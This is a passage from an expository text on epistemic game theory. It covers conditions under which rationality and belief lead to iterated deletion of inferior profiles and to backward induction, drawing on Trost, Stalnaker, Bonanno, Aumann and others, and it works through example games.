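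A common belief can still be false, so the actual profile might not survive. Trost, in *An Epistemic Characterization of Iterated Deletion of Inferior Strategy Profiles*, gives conditions in terms of belief that exclude this. At least one player must have no false beliefs. It must also be common belief that every player

- is rational,
- has no false beliefs,
- is sure of her own choice, and
- prefers any option that does at least as well at every state she considers possible and better at some.

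The last condition makes Trost's rational players strongly rational. Trost proves that these conditions allow exactly the profiles that survive the deletion of inferior profiles.

An example adapted from Trost shows why one player has to be right.

| | l | c | r | Player 2's best replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 4, 3 | r |
| m | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | l, c and r |
| d | 4, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 2 | c |

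The surviving profiles are (u, r) and all three that contain m. Suppose player 1 chooses u because she is sure that they are choosing (u, r) and that both know it, while player 2 chooses l because she is sure that player 1 is choosing m without knowing which column to expect. Each player's choice is reasonable given her beliefs. At every reachable state, the choices are also reasonable and nobody is wrong, so there is common belief in no error. But the actual profile is (u, l), which does not survive because c gives player 2 more than l does against u and never gives her less. Player 1 is playing her part of (u, r), and player 2 is playing hers of (m, l). If either were right, the actual state would be reachable and its profile would have to survive.

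Robert Stalnaker introduced the deletion of profiles in *On the Evaluation of Solution Concepts* (1994), the first systematic study of such questions with KD45 models. His players maximise expected payoffs, and he allows the better alternative to be a mixed strategy, in which the player chooses at random. Battigalli and Bonanno report that he mistakenly thought common belief in rationality and in no error guaranteed that the actual profile survives. Bonanno and Nehring found a counterexample and corrected the theorem.

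When players maximise expected payoffs, common belief and common knowledge of rationality lead to different predictions, even without a special definition of rationality. Common belief allows the strategy profiles that survive iterated deletion of strategies strictly dominated by pure or mixed strategies. Common knowledge also rules out false beliefs, so inferior profiles can be deleted as well.

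In Trost's game, strategy m always pays 2, but the mixed strategy of choosing u with probability 0.6 and d with probability 0.4 pays 2.2 on average against l or c and 2.8 against r. Someone who maximises her expected payoff would therefore never choose m, and Stalnaker's procedure leaves only (u, r). But if the payoffs are amounts of money, a risk-averse player might reasonably prefer the certain 2. Trost shows that if the players commonly believe only that each maximises expected utility, where utility increases with money, all four profiles remain possible.

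### When a player makes an unexpected move

In games where players move in turn, a player can learn during the game that one of her beliefs was wrong. Bonanno's example has three moves, and at each one a player can end the game by moving down or continue by moving across.

| Move | Who moves | Down | Across |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | d1 pays 1, 0 | a1 leads to move 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | d2 pays 0, 2 | a2 leads to move 3 |
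| 3 | Player 1 | d3 pays 3, 1 | a3 pays 2, 4 |

Backward induction solves such a game from the last move back. At the third move, player 1 prefers 3 to 2, so she would choose d3. Player 2 would therefore get 1 from a2 and 2 from d2, so she would choose d2. Player 1 would then get 0 from a1 and 1 from d1, so she chooses d1. The game ends at once, with 1 for player 1 and 0 for player 2, although both would do better if they reached the third move.

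Suppose player 2 is sure that player 1 will choose d1. To decide what to do after a1, she needs a belief about what player 1 would do at the third move. Her possibility set does not provide one, because it contains no state at which player 1 chooses a1. She believes that player 1 either does not choose a1 or later chooses d3, but she also believes this with a3 in place of d3, because she is sure that player 1 does not choose a1. Conditional probability doesn't help either, because it would require dividing by the zero probability she gives to a1.

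The model therefore has to specify how each player would revise her beliefs. For each event E that a player might learn, Bonanno gives a non-empty set of states within E that she would then consider possible. If E contains some of the states she already considers possible, she keeps exactly those. If it contains none, she is surprised, and the model has to supply new ones, for instance by ranking all the states by plausibility and selecting the most plausible ones in E.

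An S5 player is never surprised in this way. If E is true at ω, then ω is in both E and P_i(ω), so learning E only narrows what she already considered possible. A KD45 player can learn something true that she had excluded, but only at a state where she is deluded. The choice between the two logics therefore matters more in sequential games than in simultaneous ones.

The meaning of a strategy such as "d1, and then a3" is also unclear, because d1 prevents the third move. Bonanno avoids this problem by describing each state by the moves the players actually make. A player is materially rational if, whenever she actually moves, she does not believe that another action would give her a higher payoff. The relevant beliefs are those she holds when she moves, after any revision caused by earlier moves. The following model includes player 2's revised beliefs.

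| State | Moves | Player 1 considers possible | Player 2 considers possible | Player 2 after learning a1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | a1, a2, a3 | {w1} | {w1} | {w1} |
| w2 | a1, a2, d3 | {w2} | {w3} | {w1} |
| w3 | d1 | {w3} | {w3} | {w1} |
| w4 | a1, d2 | {w4} | {w4} | {w4} |

At w2, player 2 starts out sure that player 1 will choose d1. When player 1 chooses a1, player 2 concludes that the state is w1, where player 1 chooses a3 and player 2 gets 4. Player 2 therefore chooses a2, which is rational given this belief. Player 1 then chooses d3 and gets 3, the highest payoff she could get.

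At w3, player 1 chooses d1 because she believes that player 2 would answer a1 with d2. Player 2 does not move at w3, so she cannot be irrational there. Both players are therefore rational at w2 and w3, the only states reachable from w2. Their rationality is common belief at w2 before play starts, but they play a1, a2, d3 instead of the backward induction outcome.

Elchanan Ben-Porath proved a general result of this kind in 1997, and Stalnaker reached a similar conclusion. Battigalli and Bonanno's version assumes that no player is indifferent between two outcomes and that each player sees all earlier moves. If rationality is common belief at the start, the strategies players may choose are those that survive one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by iterated deletion of strictly dominated ones. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes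 does better. In the three-move game, the first round removes the plan to choose a1 and then a3. No remaining strategy is strictly dominated, so the game may end with d1, d2 or d3.

Requiring rationality to be common belief after a1 as well cannot restore backward induction here. Player 2 would then expect d3 and choose d2. If player 1 had expected this, a1 would have been irrational. Battigalli and Bonanno give the same argument for a version of the Centipede, a family of similar games in which the players take turns deciding whether to stop.

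### Aumann's theorem

Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proves that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome in games where each player sees all earlier moves. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) presents the theorem using partitions and assumes that each player knows her own strategy. "Rational" here means substantively rational, which requires that a player would choose rationally at each of her possible moves, including any she knows she will not reach.

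With this definition, the argument follows backward induction. At every state in the relevant cell of the meet, player 1's strategy includes d3. Player 2 knows this, so her strategy includes d2. Player 1 knows that, and therefore chooses d1.

Critics objected to the assumption about unreached moves. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) showed that the Centipede does not need it, because common knowledge of material rationality is enough. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, so it covers Bonanno's game. To prove it for three moves, suppose material rationality is common knowledge at ω, and let M be the cell of the meet that contains ω.

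1. At any state in M where the players reach the third move, player 1 chooses d3.
2. Suppose player 2 chooses a2 at some state in M. She knows her own choice, so she knows that d3 will follow and that she will get 1. But she could have had 2, so her choice is irrational. Hence she always chooses d2 when she gets to move.
3. Suppose player 1 chooses a1 at some state in M. She knows that d2 will follow and give her 0, when d1 would have given her 1. Hence she always chooses d1.

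This version relies only on choices the players actually make. Aumann stresses that in some other games, common knowledge of material rationality does not lead to backward induction.

Rationality must also depend on what a player knows when she moves. Aumann shows this with an example that we can adapt to Bonanno's payoffs.

| State | Player 1's strategy | Player 2's strategy | Player 1's initial cell | Player 2's initial cell |
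|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | a1, then d3 | a2 | {x} | {x, y} |
| y | d1, with a3 planned | a2 | {y, z} | {x, y} |
| z | d1, with a3 planned | d2 | {y, z} | {z} |

At x, player 2 does not know at the start that d2 would be better for her than a2, because she cannot yet rule out y, where player 1 would choose a3 if play got that far. Her choice of a2 is therefore rational given her initial knowledge. But once player 1 has chosen a1, player 2 can rule out y and knows that d3 will follow, so a2 is a mistake. If we judged players by their initial knowledge, rationality would be common knowledge at all three states, and at x the players would still reach the third move.

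Aumann's theorem and Bonanno's counterexample differ in whether the players have common belief in no error. At w2, player 2 is wrong about the first move and player 1 knows it, so they lack this common belief. If they had it, nobody would be deluded at any reachable state, and the three steps of Aumann's argument would work throughout the reachable set. Player 1 would then choose d1 at every reachable state, and also at the actual state, because she is certain of her first move. Common belief in material rationality and in no error is therefore enough for backward induction in this game, even if some of the players' beliefs are false.

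This does not extend to every sequential game. Battigalli and Bonanno describe a four-player game in which every Nash equilibrium gives each player 7. In their model, no player has a false belief, and the players commonly believe that this is so and that everyone is rational, yet they receive 2, 2, 2 and 10. Stalnaker had claimed that these conditions always lead to a Nash equilibrium outcome, but he later supplied this counterexample himself.

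### What would happen after a deviation

Stalnaker also disputed Aumann's 1995 conclusion about substantive rationality. In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern traces the disagreement to how each interprets the condition "if the player were to reach this move". Aumann supposes that the players have reached the move but keep the strategies they have at the actual state. Stalnaker considers the most similar situation in which they do reach it, where their beliefs about each other may differ from those at the actual state. Player 2 can then be substantively rational and still choose a2 after a1, if a1 would convince her that player 1 will also choose a3.

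Ken Binmore had argued since 1987 that rational players would not necessarily follow backward induction after someone had departed from it. This is compatible with Aumann's theorem, which concerns only what happens when player 1 stops at once, because nobody chooses a1 at any state in M. But it makes the theorem less useful as an explanation of why she stops. She has to consider how player 2 would respond to a1, and common knowledge of rationality does not settle this unless we also assume that player 2 would not change her mind about player 1.

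In *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994), Dieter Balkenborg and Eyal Winter use Aumann's framework, with a separate player for each move, but require the players to know less. Each player has to know that the others are rational at later moves, but not at earlier ones. So player 2 could regard a1 as a mistake and still expect d3.

Whether such an expectation is reasonable depends partly on who makes the later move. Battigalli and Bonanno consider players whose beliefs satisfy epistemic independence: information about one opponent does not change what they believe about another. If different people made the first and third moves in our game, player 2 would learn nothing about the third mover from a surprising first move. In games where nobody moves more than once in any play, initial common belief in rationality and independence leads to backward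 induction. When the same person moves twice, her first move is evidence about her second. Even with different people, independence is a substantive assumption, because two people who cannot influence each other may still think in similar ways.

Another proposal is that players should keep believing in each other's rationality for as long as they can. A player strongly believes an event if she is certain of it at the start and after every sequence of moves that does not contradict it. After a1, player 2 can still think that player 1 is rational, because a1 followed by d3 is sensible if player 1 expects a2. Player 2 would then expect d3 and choose d2. If player 1 anticipated this, she would choose d1.

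Battigalli and Bonanno generalise this to a sequence of assumptions: everyone is rational, everyone strongly believes this, everyone strongly believes both of these assumptions together, and so on. If nobody is indifferent between two outcomes, these assumptions lead to the backward induction outcome.

After a deviation, the players may still expect moves that differ from those backward induction predicts. In an example from Philip Reny, it is rational for player 1 to move across at first only if she plans to move across again later. If player 2 sees the first move and still believes that player 1 is rational, she must expect player 1 to move across at her next move too, although backward induction predicts that player 1 would move down. The predicted outcome is the same under either expectation because player 1 never makes the first move across.
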